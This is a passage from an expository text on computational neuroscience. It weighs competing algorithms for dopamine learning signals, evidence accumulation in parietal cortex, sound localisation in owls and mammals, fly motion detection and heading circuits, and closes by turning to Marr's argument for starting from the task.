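Stimulating dopamine neurons also changes monkeys' preferences. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes an experiment in which one picture led to juice and another to juice plus stimulation of these neurons. The neurons came to respond more strongly to the second picture, and within 20 to 25 repetitions the monkeys preferred it.

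These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine can drive learning. They don't show that it carries a temporal-difference error, because any theory in which dopamine promotes learning predicts much the same results. In the simple temporal-difference algorithm, a positive error should make the preceding cue more valuable. Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested this in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) by stimulating dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. In all three experiments, the stimulation led the rats to associate the earlier cues with the events that followed, but the cues gained no value.

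### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The 1997 model treats the error as a single number that all the neurons broadcast. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that different dopamine neurons use different predictions. They took the idea from distributional reinforcement learning, which computer scientists had developed so that programs could learn the whole range of possible rewards as well as their average.

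It works by weighting good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a cue leads to 1 or 9 drops of juice with equal probability. If both kinds of surprise count equally, the prediction settles at the average, 5. If good surprises count three times as much, it settles at 7, because the upward pull of 3 × (9 − 7) balances the downward pull of 7 − 1. If bad surprises count three times as much, it settles at 3. A reward of 6 drops would therefore excite neurons that predict 3 or 5 and inhibit those that predict 7.

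This theory predicts that neurons that weight good surprises more heavily should need a larger reward before they switch from inhibition to excitation. That relationship would be better evidence for the theory than variety alone, since neurons vary for many reasons. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* reports that the recordings showed this relationship, and that investigators could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity. The paper also suggests that the asymmetry may come from a general process by which neurons scale their responses.

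*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar relationship in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys. The neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises. Measuring this difference tests the learning process as well as its end result.

### Looking backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different algorithm. Instead of predicting what will follow a cue, as temporal-difference learning does, it starts from an important event, such as a reward, and searches memory for cues that came before it more often than chance would explain. In this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

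An animal can convert these backward associations into predictions with Bayes' rule. Suppose it has heard 20 tones and received 10 rewards, 8 of them after a tone. The probability that a given reward followed a tone is 0.8. Multiplying by the ratio of rewards to tones, 10/20, gives 0.4, the probability that a reward follows a tone.

In simulations, the new algorithm reproduced many of the classic results that people had taken as support for prediction errors. This is mimicry again, and Jeong and colleagues dealt with it by designing eleven tests on which the two algorithms disagreed. They measured dopamine release in mice with a fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens, the region with the strongest evidence for temporal-difference errors. Five of the tests were:

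| What the mice experienced | Temporal-difference prediction | Retrospective prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experience of sugar water, at random times about 12 seconds apart | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
| The same, comparing short and long gaps between drops | Larger response after a short gap | Larger response after a long gap | Larger after a long gap |
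| The wait between a tone and sugar grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dip at the second tone | Smaller but positive response | Smaller but positive response |
| A laser inhibits dopamine neurons from the second of two cues until the sugar | No learning, and a dip at the first cue | Slower learning, with a positive response to the first cue | All the mice learned, with a positive response to the first cue |

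The first result is especially hard to explain with temporal-difference learning, because the first few drops should be at least as surprising as any later reward. The mice licked eagerly from the first delivery, which suggests they didn't need time to discover that sugar water was good. Another test is less settled. Jeong and colleagues did not see the dopamine response move gradually backwards from the reward to the cue, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift earlier in 2022.

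The tests count against temporal-difference learning with its usual assumptions about how animals divide up time. Jeong and colleagues admitted that other assumptions might fit their data, but they thought the choice of assumptions was so unrestricted that the theory could not currently be proved wrong.

### Replies and new evidence

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, defended temporal-difference learning with an experiment on extra rewards. If mice receive ten rewards, each after tone A, and the experimenter adds ten more without tone A, the probability that tone A preceded a given reward falls from 100% to 50%, whether or not another cue announces the extra rewards. On the simplest version of the retrospective account, the response to tone A should therefore fall equally in both cases.

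Qian and colleagues found that licking and dopamine responses to the original cue decreased when the extra rewards came without warning, but stayed the same when another cue announced them. Temporal-difference learning can explain this difference. Unannounced rewards make the time between trials more valuable, so the original cue signals less of an improvement. When the rewards are announced, the model can assign most of the credit for them to their own cue. This explanation works only if the model represents the time between trials in a suitable way.

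*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that mice may treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly interchangeable. Every cued reward would then still follow something like the original cue, which would protect the association. This is plausible, but it gives the retrospective account an adjustable assumption of its own. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) found that rats' dopamine responses in a similar task fitted the retrospective model better than standard reinforcement learning.

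*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory that proposed the retrospective account, tested a more precise prediction. Mice took 94 trials to learn that a tone led to sugar water when trials were about 60 seconds apart, but only 8.8 when they were 600 seconds apart, which is about an hour and a half of training in both cases. Giving another group only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, didn't speed up learning, so the effect wasn't due to having fewer trials in a session.

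The retrospective algorithm updates its associations only when a reward arrives. When rewards are rare, it has to learn more from each one to cover the same stretch of past experience. It therefore made the surprising prediction that leaving out half the rewards would halve the number of rewards mice needed to learn. The mice needed 45, compared with 94 when no rewards were left out. The rule failed when trials were an hour apart. It predicted that the mice would need 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6.

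Standard temporal-difference learning doesn't predict this relationship because the learning rate is a free parameter. When Burke and colleagues added the relationship by hand, the temporal-difference model came much closer to the data, though it still fitted less well. They also found that the dopamine response to the cue appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, while the dip when a reward was missing took about 107. In the usual temporal-difference model, the dip should develop with or before the cue response.

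Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) propose a third possibility in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, which is that learning depends on how much information a cue gives an animal about when a reward will come. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either significantly improve the temporal-difference framework or abandon it. They regard the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors as one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, and they consider evidence that dopamine supports learning without any reward a more basic problem for the theory. As of 2026, the bursts and dips in dopamine activity are well established, but researchers have not established which algorithm produces them.

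### Adding up evidence

An inspector can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to decide whether they are drifting left or right. Each glimpse indicates the correct direction 60% of the time. A rightward glimpse multiplies the odds of rightward motion by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a leftward glimpse divides them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this into addition, so the monkey only has to keep a running total and stop when the total reaches an upper or lower bound.

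If the monkey stops when one direction is ahead by three glimpses, the odds that it is right are about 3.4 to 1, or 77%, and it needs about 8 glimpses on average. Waiting for a lead of six raises accuracy to 92% but takes about 25 glimpses. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978, is the continuous version. The running total starts at 0, drifts towards the correct bound at an average rate *v*, and wanders because of noise of size *s*. With bounds at *a* and −*a*, the results are

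probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*va*/*s*²)

With all three quantities set to 1, accuracy is 88% and the average time is 0.76. Doubling the drift, as stronger motion would, raises accuracy to 98% and shortens the time to 0.48. Doubling the bound instead also raises accuracy to 98%, but lengthens the time to 1.93. The model therefore explains why easy decisions are faster and more accurate, and why people can trade speed for accuracy.

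This kind of behaviour is still weak evidence for adding. Gabriel Stine and colleagues showed in 2020 that an observer who never adds anything up and just waits for one strong enough glimpse can produce very similar choices and response times. To tell the two procedures apart, investigators had to look for the running total itself.

### Ramps and steps in the parietal cortex

Michael Shadlen and William Newsome looked for it in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. Many neurons there fire when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. In the task, the monkey reported which way the dots were moving by looking at one of two targets, so a neuron tuned to one target might represent the evidence for choosing it.

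*Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (2012) describes how the average firing rate climbed while the monkey watched the dots, and climbed faster when the motion was stronger. The rate then reached the same level just before the eye movement, however strong the motion was. This looked very much like a running total rising to a bound.

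However, these were averages over many trials. Suppose that a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second on every trial, and that on five trials the jumps come at 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds. The average rises through 18, 26, 34 and 42 to 50, which looks like a ramp, although the neuron never fires at the intermediate rates. If stronger motion makes the jumps come earlier and closer together, the ramp becomes steeper. If all the jumps happen before the eye movement, the average reaches the same level by then, whatever the strength of the motion. Sudden steps can reproduce both features that suggested accumulation, and more trials of the same kind would only make the average smoother.

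It is hard to tell a ramp in firing rate from a step by looking at single trials from a single neuron. At 30 spikes per second, a neuron fires about three times in a tenth of a second, and random variation typically adds or removes nearly two spikes.

In 2015, Kenneth Latimer and colleagues used a statistical model of each possibility to test which better explained the exact spike times. The stepping model explained them better for most of the 40 neurons they examined. Shadlen and colleagues replied that the analysis made unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that the stepping model was worse at explaining other known results.

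The outcome also depended on how flexible the ramping model was. In 2019, David Zoltowski, Latimer and others allowed the ramps to start from a non-zero firing rate and to level off as they rose. This version explained roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. The first comparison had tested steps against one kind of ramp, which is a much narrower question than whether the brain accumulates evidence.

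### Following a single decision

Recording many neurons at once reduces the noise. If 100 neurons fire independently at 30 spikes per second, they produce about 300 spikes in a tenth of a second, with a typical variation of about 17. But according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025), LIP neurons tuned to the same place are scattered with little or no anatomical order, so older methods couldn't record many of them together.

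Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, solved this with probes that record from hundreds of neurons at once. They combined the activity into one weighted sum and followed it through individual decisions. The sum drifted at a rate that depended on the motion, and it wandered differently on every trial. This wandering helped predict the monkey's choice and how long the monkey took to make it. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, describe the result as further evidence for drift-diffusion.

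The wandering matters more than the upward trend, because averaging over neurons can create false ramps just as averaging over trials can. If every neuron stepped at its own random moment, the sum would still rise smoothly, and in nearly the same way on every trial with the same motion, because the random timings would mostly cancel out. If all the neurons stepped together, the sum would jump. Diffusion instead predicts shared fluctuations that build up over time. Their variance should grow in proportion to time, and the totals at 200 and 400 milliseconds should have a correlation of √(200/400), about 0.71. The recordings roughly fitted this pattern. Individual neurons might still step, as long as a shared, gradually changing signal controls when they do.

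*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) shows how ramps and steps could belong to one process. In its model of rats judging streams of clicks, each neuron's firing depends on the running total through one weight before the total reaches a bound and another afterwards. A neuron whose first weight is zero stays flat until the total reaches the bound and then steps, while one with a large first weight follows the total from the start. It may therefore have been a mistake to ask whether the neurons as a group ramp or step.

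The activity of the target neurons also mixes the decision with the plan to move the eyes. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026), a monkey first looks at a neutral blue target to show that it has decided, and only later at one of two red targets to show what it decided. Recordings from 3,566 neurons in LIP suggest that the area represents these two parts of a decision separately but in a coordinated way.

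### Switching off the area that carries the signal

A signal can follow a decision closely without helping to make it, like the wire in the cash register that only drives an indicator lamp. In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues used a drug to silence LIP while monkeys judged moving dots, and found no measurable effect on the monkeys' accuracy. Silencing MT, a visual area that responds to motion, badly impaired their decisions. The drug was working in LIP, since it biased the monkeys' eye movements in a task where they could choose freely between targets.

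*Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018) notes a similar result in rodents and suggests that LIP's decision signals might be feedback from other areas. Another explanation is that several areas accumulate evidence, and the others can compensate when one stops working.

*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022) supports the second explanation. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain biased four monkeys' decisions at first, but the bias faded while the neurons were still inactive. This recovery happened both within a session and over several sessions. An experimenter who averaged over the whole period could easily have missed the effect. Katz's result therefore shows that monkeys can decide without a working LIP, but not that LIP normally plays no part.

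Disturbing a single component of the algorithm can be more informative than silencing the area that seems to contain it. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023), experimenters inactivated part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. LIP activity then built up for longer and reached about 26 spikes per second just before the decision ended, compared with about 21 normally. A control injection of salt water had no effect. We would expect this if LIP carries the running total and the superior colliculus helps detect when that total reaches the bound, but it is hard to explain if LIP only receives a copy of a finished decision.

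### When a famous algorithm fits too easily

Temporal-difference learning and drift-diffusion are families of algorithms, so the same complaint applies to them as to Bayesian models, that modellers can adjust them to fit almost anything. For example, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The standard model predicts no error there, because the discounted value of the next moment equals the current value. But if value climbs more steeply as the animal gets closer, say from 1 to 4, 9 and 16, then with γ = 0.9 the errors are 2.6, 4.1 and 5.4, which also ramp up. Dudhabhate and Costa describe this as a straightforward adjustment. It may be correct, but once modellers can make it, neither a ramp nor its absence is strong evidence against temporal-difference learning.

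Drift-diffusion has the same problem. Matt Jones and Ehtibar Dzhafarov proved in 2014 that if the rate of accumulation can vary from trial to trial in any way the modeller likes, the model can fit any pattern of choices and response times. In practice, modellers assume that the rate follows a bell curve, and much of the model's ability to make testable predictions depends on that assumption. The proof that Wald's test is the fastest possible assumes that every decision is equally difficult, so it doesn't automatically apply to experiments, which usually mix easy and hard trials. When difficulty varies, the best policy can be to accept weaker evidence as time passes.

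These gaps are easy to overlook because an engineering algorithm is already known to work, so a partial match can look like a discovery of how the brain does it. The same mistake is easy to make when someone proposes that a trained network runs gradient descent internally. As with Bayesian models, the remedy is to fix the adjustable parts before the test. For temporal-difference learning, that means specifying how the animal represents the time since a cue and the time between trials. Instead of specifying the representation by hand, Qian and colleagues also used temporal-difference errors to train recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. The networks developed representations similar to the one that had worked best in their hand-built models.

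## Checking an algorithm against a mapped circuit: sound direction, visual motion and heading

The disputes over dopamine and LIP are partly about circuits that nobody has fully mapped. Researchers know far more about the wiring of some circuits in owls and flies. They can compare this wiring with algorithms that others proposed years earlier for working out where a sound comes from, which way an image is moving, and which way an animal is facing.

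### Delay lines in the owl

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. For two microphones 20 centimetres apart, a sound from 20 degrees to the right arrives about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) earlier at the right one. A neuron's spike lasts several times as long, but in 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for neurons to measure such short delays.

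His scheme uses axons, the fibres that carry spikes, as delay lines, since a spike takes longer to travel further. The axons lead to coincidence detectors, neurons that fire most when spikes from both ears arrive together. The left ear's axon runs along a row of detectors from one end, and the right ear's axon runs along it from the other. Suppose the row has five detectors, a spike takes 100 microseconds to get from one to the next, and a sound reaches the right ear at time 0 and the left ear at 200. The spikes then arrive at these times:

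| Detector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike from the left ear | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Spike from the right ear | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Only B receives both spikes at once. A sound from straight ahead would make C respond most, and a sound from the left would make D or E respond most, so the position of the most active neuron gives the direction of the sound.

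Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found this arrangement in the barn owl. Axons from the two sides enter the nucleus laminaris, a brainstem area, from opposite faces, and their signals arrive later the further they travel across it. A neuron there responds most when the delay between the ears cancels the difference between its two internal delays. In *Marr’s three levels of analysis are not useful*, Pillow (2024) accepts that starting from the task succeeded here, but considers the problem an easy one.

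The intermediate quantities therefore match very well, and the owl's errors fit too. A 5-kilohertz tone repeats every 200 microseconds, so a lead of 150 microseconds at the right ear looks the same as a lead of 50 at the left. Kourosh Saberi and colleagues reported in 1999 that owls turn towards such phantom positions when a sound contains only a narrow band of frequencies. But any method that compares the timing of two waves would make this mistake, so these errors aren't specific evidence for delay lines.

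Intervention experiments give coarser evidence. In 1984 Terry Takahashi, Andrew Moiseff and Konishi injected a local anaesthetic into the area that supplies the coincidence detectors. Neurons further along the pathway became less selective for time differences but kept their selectivity for differences in loudness. This shows which pathway carries the timing information. A stricter test would be to lengthen one set of axons and check whether the owl's aim shifts by the predicted amount.

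### Why mammals may do it differently

Mammals also have coincidence detectors. In 1990, Tom Yin and Joseph Chan recorded from them in the cat's medial superior olive (MSO), a brainstem area that receives signals from both ears. It is less clear whether mammals have Jeffress's row of delays.

If they did, different neurons should prefer different delays, spread over the range that the animal's head can produce. In 2001, David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer found that in guinea pigs the delay a neuron preferred depended instead on the sound frequency it was tuned to, and was typically about an eighth of a cycle. At 250 hertz, where a cycle lasts 4,000 microseconds, that is 500 microseconds, longer than any delay a guinea pig's head produces.

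In 2002, Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and colleagues followed this up in gerbils by recording from MSO neurons while blocking glycine, a transmitter that inhibits them. The neurons' preferred delays shifted to around zero. If axon lengths alone set these preferences, blocking inhibition should not have changed them.

McAlpine and Grothe favoured an algorithm with two broad channels. Most neurons on each side of the brain prefer sounds that reach the opposite ear first, and the brain compares the total activity on the two sides. Suppose neurons tuned to 500 hertz fire between 0 and 100 spikes per second, following a cosine curve that peaks when the sound reaches the opposite ear 250 microseconds early. A sound from straight ahead makes neurons on both sides fire at 85 spikes per second. If the sound moves so that it reaches the right ear 100 microseconds early, the rate rises to 95 on the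 left side of the brain and falls to 73 on the right. A neuron whose peak was at zero would only drop from 100 to 98, and would drop just as much for a sound equally far to the left. A peak outside the natural range is therefore useful because it puts the steepest part of the curve where the animal needs precision.

Both parts of this account are still in dispute. Marcel van der Heijden and colleagues recorded from gerbil MSO neurons in 2013 and concluded that the timing of the excitatory inputs sets the preferred delay. Michael Myoga, Grothe and colleagues replied in 2014 with evidence from brain slices that inhibition can shift it. Shotaro Karino and colleagues re-examined the cat's axons in 2011 and found patterns that looked like delay lines but couldn't account for the neurons' preferred delays.

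The idea that the brain compares total activity on its two sides also has problems. William Jenkins and Bruce Masterton showed in 1982 that damage to one side of a cat's auditory pathway, above the MSO, mainly affects its ability to locate sounds on the opposite side. If the brain only compared two totals, losing one should make sounds on both sides harder to locate. In 2013 Dan Goodman, Victor Benichoux and Romain Brette simulated neurons hearing realistic sounds and found that two totals contained too little information to explain how well animals locate sounds. Using the differences between individual neurons worked much better, even with neurons from only one side of the brain.

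For mammals, Jeffress's model matches the outputs and one intermediate step, coincidence detection. The orderly set of axonal delays is missing or doubtful, and the gerbil experiment contradicted the model's simplest prediction about the effect of intervening.

### Two ways to detect motion

A single light-sensitive cell responds the same way whether a spot crosses it from the left or the right. To detect direction, a circuit must compare at least two points in the image over time. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a way to do this, based on how beetles turned when they saw moving patterns. Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed another in 1965 for cells in the rabbit's retina.

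Take two neighbouring points, A on the left and B on the right, and a detector for rightward motion. The Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator delays the signal from A by one time step and multiplies it by the signal from B. The Barlow-Levick detector passes on the signal from A unless a delayed signal from B vetoes it. If a spot of light takes one time step to get from one point to the other, the outputs are:

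| Stimulus | Correlator | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Spot moves right, from A to B | 1 | 1 |
| Spot moves left, from B to A | 0 | 0 |
| Flash at A only | 0 | 1 |
| Flash at B only | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits detect the direction of motion correctly, but they differ in how the response to a moving spot compares with the sum of the responses to separate flashes at A and B. In the correlator, rightward motion gives 1 while the responses to the flashes sum to 0, so the circuit enhances the response to motion in the preferred direction. In the veto circuit, leftward motion gives 0 while the responses to the flashes sum to 1, so the circuit suppresses the response to motion in the opposite, or "null", direction.

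The full correlator also has a mirror-image unit for leftward motion and subtracts its output. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019) write in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* that researchers valued this model because it made precise predictions they wouldn't have guessed. For example, the speed that produces the strongest response depends on the spacing of the stripes. If a correlator responds most when one stripe passes per second, that speed is 20 degrees per second for stripes 20 degrees apart and 40 for stripes 40 degrees apart. Large motion-sensitive neurons in the fly, called tangential cells, behave this way.

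The correlator also predicts an error when the dark and bright parts of a moving pattern swap at each step. Multiplying a dark signal (−1) by a bright one (+1) gives a negative result, which indicates motion in the wrong direction. Flies make the same error, an illusion known as reverse phi. For decades, then, the correlator matched the fly's outputs, including its errors.

### What the fly's wiring showed

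Tangential cells add up signals from a large part of the image, so the comparison between neighbouring points has to happen earlier. The cells that make this comparison were too small for standard electrical recording. In 2013 Matthew Maisak and colleagues identified them as T4 and T5 cells, using a protein that glows when a neuron's calcium level rises. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. Each kind has four subtypes, one each for motion up, down, forwards and backwards. None of the cells that provide their input is selective for direction.

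Blocking T4 and T5 cells confirmed their role. Flies with both types blocked no longer turned with a moving pattern, and blocking only T4 removed the response to bright edges. The fly also carries out the correlator's subtraction step, using inhibitory cells that carry the signal from T4 and T5 cells tuned to the opposite direction, so it doesn't need a second detector for each subtraction. Silencing these inhibitory cells removed the tangential cells' negative response to motion in the null direction but left their positive response to motion in the preferred direction unchanged.

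The original correlator explains reverse phi by multiplying bright signals by dark ones, so the separation of the two was unexpected. Borst and colleagues describe simulations in which separate bright and dark pathways produce the same illusion, because the input cells keep responding for a while after each change. Other recordings suggest that bright and dark signals do interact in T4 and T5, though not by simple multiplication. Reverse phi is therefore weaker evidence for the correlator than it had seemed.

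Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, tested directly for enhancement and suppression. They used a telescope to shine light on single points of the fly's visual grid and measured calcium in individual T4 cells. Each cell showed enhancement on the side where motion in its preferred direction enters the receptive field, suppression on the opposite side, and both effects in between. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* (2017) extended this finding to all four subtypes of both T4 and T5.

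Haag and colleagues proposed a detector with three inputs. It multiplies a direct signal from the centre by a delayed signal from one side, then divides the product by a delayed signal from the other side. Suppose each signal is 1 when the centre responds, except that a recent flash on one side raises that side's delayed signal to 2. Motion in the preferred direction raises the multiplying signal and gives 1 × 2/1 = 2, while motion in the opposite (null) direction raises the dividing signal and gives 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. The ratio of preferred to null response is therefore 4 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for multiplication or division alone.

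In simulations, detectors with only one mechanism responded almost as strongly to null motion as to preferred motion. But once the model subtracted the outputs of opposite detectors, all three versions gave similar responses. Decades of recordings from tangential cells had measured signals after this subtraction, so they could hardly have shown which mechanism the fly used.

The wiring fits the three-input detector well. A reconstruction from electron microscope images showed that the dendrites of T4 cells receive input from fast cells at their centre and mostly from slower cells at their two ends. But each T4 or T5 cell has at least seven or eight types of input, and the model needs only three.

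### How a neuron might multiply

Calcium rises after a neuron's voltage changes, so an effect in the calcium signal may not come from how the cell combines its inputs. Eyal Gruntman and colleagues recorded the voltage of T4 cells in 2018 and found suppression but no enhancement. Carl Wienecke and colleagues found neither effect in voltage signals that year, and suggested that both could appear when voltage is converted into a calcium signal.

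Groschner, Malis and colleagues argued in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (2022) that T4 does multiply, through release from inhibition. One of its input cells, Mi9, is active in the dark and keeps chloride channels in T4 open, which makes excitation less effective. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction switches Mi9 off just before the excitatory signal arrives. With fewer channels open, T4's electrical resistance rises by about 47%. Voltage is current times resistance, so a current that would have changed the voltage by 10 millivolts now changes it by nearly 15.

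They then reduced the number of these channels genetically. In normal T4 cells, an edge moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction produced 73% of the response to preferred motion. In the altered cells it produced 90%, so they were less selective, as the model had predicted. The altered flies also turned too much in response to bright edges but not dark ones. An earlier experiment had found that silencing Mi9 slightly strengthened turning. That result makes more sense if the mechanism mainly sharpens the cell's tuning than if it only boosts responses to preferred motion.

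So the fly uses delays and a nonlinear comparison, as both old models require, but its circuit doesn't match either model as originally proposed. Interventions support the roles of T4 and T5 and the later subtraction, but the exact operation inside T4 is still disputed.

### Training a network with the fly's wiring

A wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each synapse acts or how fast each cell responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tried to fill in these details by training a network of 45,669 model neurons of 64 types, connected as in the fly. Neurons of the same type shared their settings, so there were only 734 numbers to learn. They trained the network to estimate motion in scenes from an animated film, without using any recordings of neural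 activity.

They trained 50 versions and examined the ten that did the task best. Taken together, these ten correctly predicted whether cells prefer light or dark for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the preference. They also predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion and that their main input cells don't. Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the full wiring but random settings, the network still predicted light and dark preferences correctly, but it predicted direction preferences poorly.

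The models didn't all use the same mechanism. The T4 cells that should prefer upward motion did so in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. Average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group performed only slightly better. In the models that preferred downward motion, two input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Measuring either the T4 cells or these inputs in a real fly would rule out those models.

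Like Gruntman's recordings, the best models showed suppression without enhancement. This is weak evidence about multiplication in T4, because the model neurons only add their input currents, so they can't reproduce the change in resistance that Groschner and colleagues measured.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) later tested all 50 released models and found that only 190 of their 400 T4 and T5 cell types had a preferred direction within 45 degrees of the correct one. Random preferences would give about 100. Silencing T4 and T5 output mostly destroyed the tested motion responses in 40 models, but two models still passed on at least six of eight clips. Real flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated light-to-dark gradients, and no model reproduced this for both orientations of the pattern.

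*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) combined edited weights from two of the trained models into a single model with accurate direction preferences in all T4 and T5 subtypes. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025 that connectivity alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, but that adding recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can.

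### A compass made of neurons

An animal can keep track of its heading in the dark by adding up its turns. Rats have cells that each fire when the animal faces a particular direction. To explain these cells, William Skaggs and colleagues, and also Kechen Zhang, proposed in the 1990s that the brain keeps track of heading with a ring attractor.

The neurons can be pictured in a circle, one for each heading. Neighbours excite each other, and every active neuron inhibits the whole ring. Activity therefore gathers into a "bump", whose position represents the heading, and a second bump can't last. For example, if each bump gives itself 10 units of excitation and sends 6 units of inhibition to every neuron, a lone bump has a net input of 10 − 6 = 4 and sustains itself without any outside signal. With two bumps, each is inhibited by both and has a net input of 10 − 12 = −2, so both shrink until the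 weaker one disappears and the stronger one recovers.

The bump has to move when the animal turns. In one version of the model, two additional groups of neurons copy the bump's position and send excitation back to the ring, with one group's output shifted a step clockwise and the other's a step anticlockwise. Their effects cancel when the animal is still. A turn makes one group more active, which pushes the bump around the ring.

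In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a bump of activity in the fruit fly's "compass neurons", in a physically ring-shaped part of the brain called the ellipsoid body. The bump moves around the ring as the fly turns, stays in place when the fly stops, and still tracks its heading in darkness. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) identified neurons that respond to left or right turns and connect back to the compass neurons with the offset needed to move the bump.

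Interventions gave equally good results. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create an artificial bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump vanished, and the circuit maintained the new one after the light went off. The same year, Jonathan Green and colleagues stimulated the turning neurons, which moved the bump even though the fly did not turn.

Some of the evidence is weaker. The bump is about 82 degrees wide at half its height, and *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* (2017) reproduced this width, but only because its connections were chosen to do so. Conventional theory also implied that a ring with so few neurons would make errors because its bump would settle at only a limited number of headings. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) reports that the fly's bump moves more smoothly than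 this, and shows that a small ring can do the same if its connections are precisely tuned. So the simple model matched the outputs, the intermediate quantities and the effects of intervention, but needed refinement to match the errors.

The ring attractor made such specific predictions because its neurons have to maintain one another's activity. If landmarks alone drove the compass neurons, there would be a bump in the light but not in the dark. If a single neuron represented the heading by its firing rate, there would be no bump at all. If each compass neuron had its own separate memory, an artificial bump could exist alongside the old one. A ring attractor rules out all three outcomes, whatever the exact strengths of its synapses. Researchers were lucky that the fly's neurons lie in order of heading, so one microscope image can show the whole pattern. In mammals, head-direction cells are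 spread over several brain regions. Their activity moves around a ring-shaped set of patterns, as the model predicts, but nobody has been able to measure how the cells connect.

### One task, different algorithms

Species may use different algorithms for the same task because their nervous systems have different mechanisms, just as a digital computer and a laser perform a Fourier transform differently in Marr's example. The physical conditions in which an animal does the task also affect which algorithm works best. In 2004, Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated which arrangement of preferred delays would be most accurate for different head sizes and sound frequencies. Two channels were best for a small head and low frequencies, while delays spread over the whole range were best for a larger head or higher frequencies.

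The reason is that the delay spans much less of a sound wave's cycle in the gerbil than in the owl. A gerbil's head produces delays of up to about 130 microseconds, which is 0.065 of a cycle at 500 hertz, so neurons with peaks in that range would respond almost identically. An owl's head produces delays of up to about 250 microseconds, or 1.25 cycles at 5 kilohertz, so the difference between two broad channels would give the same value for several directions. The owl can use such high frequencies because its auditory neurons fire in step with sounds of up to about 9 kilohertz, well above the limit for most mammals.

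Ancestry may matter as well. In 2008, Christine Köppl and Carr found a map of delays in the chicken, although chickens don't hunt by ear. Birds and mammals evolved eardrums separately, so their circuits for comparing the two ears probably have separate origins too.

Circuits with different wiring can still run the same algorithm. The compass neurons form a closed ring in the fruit fly but an arc in locusts and bees. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) modelled the fly and locust circuits and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly model responded faster to turns, while the locust model was more robust to noise.

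## Whether to start from the task or from the mechanism

Jeffress came up with delay lines by thinking about how to locate a sound, forty years before Carr and Konishi found them in the owl. But researchers learned that the fly's T4 cells combine two ways of detecting motion only by recording from them. Marr recommended working from the task to the mechanism, as Jeffress did, but neuroscientists still disagree about whether Marr was right.

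### Marr's argument for the task

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The computations behind perception depend more on the problems an animal has to solve than on the hardware that solves them.
2. The three levels are only loosely coupled. There is a wide choice at each one, and explaining it raises questions that are largely independent of the other two.
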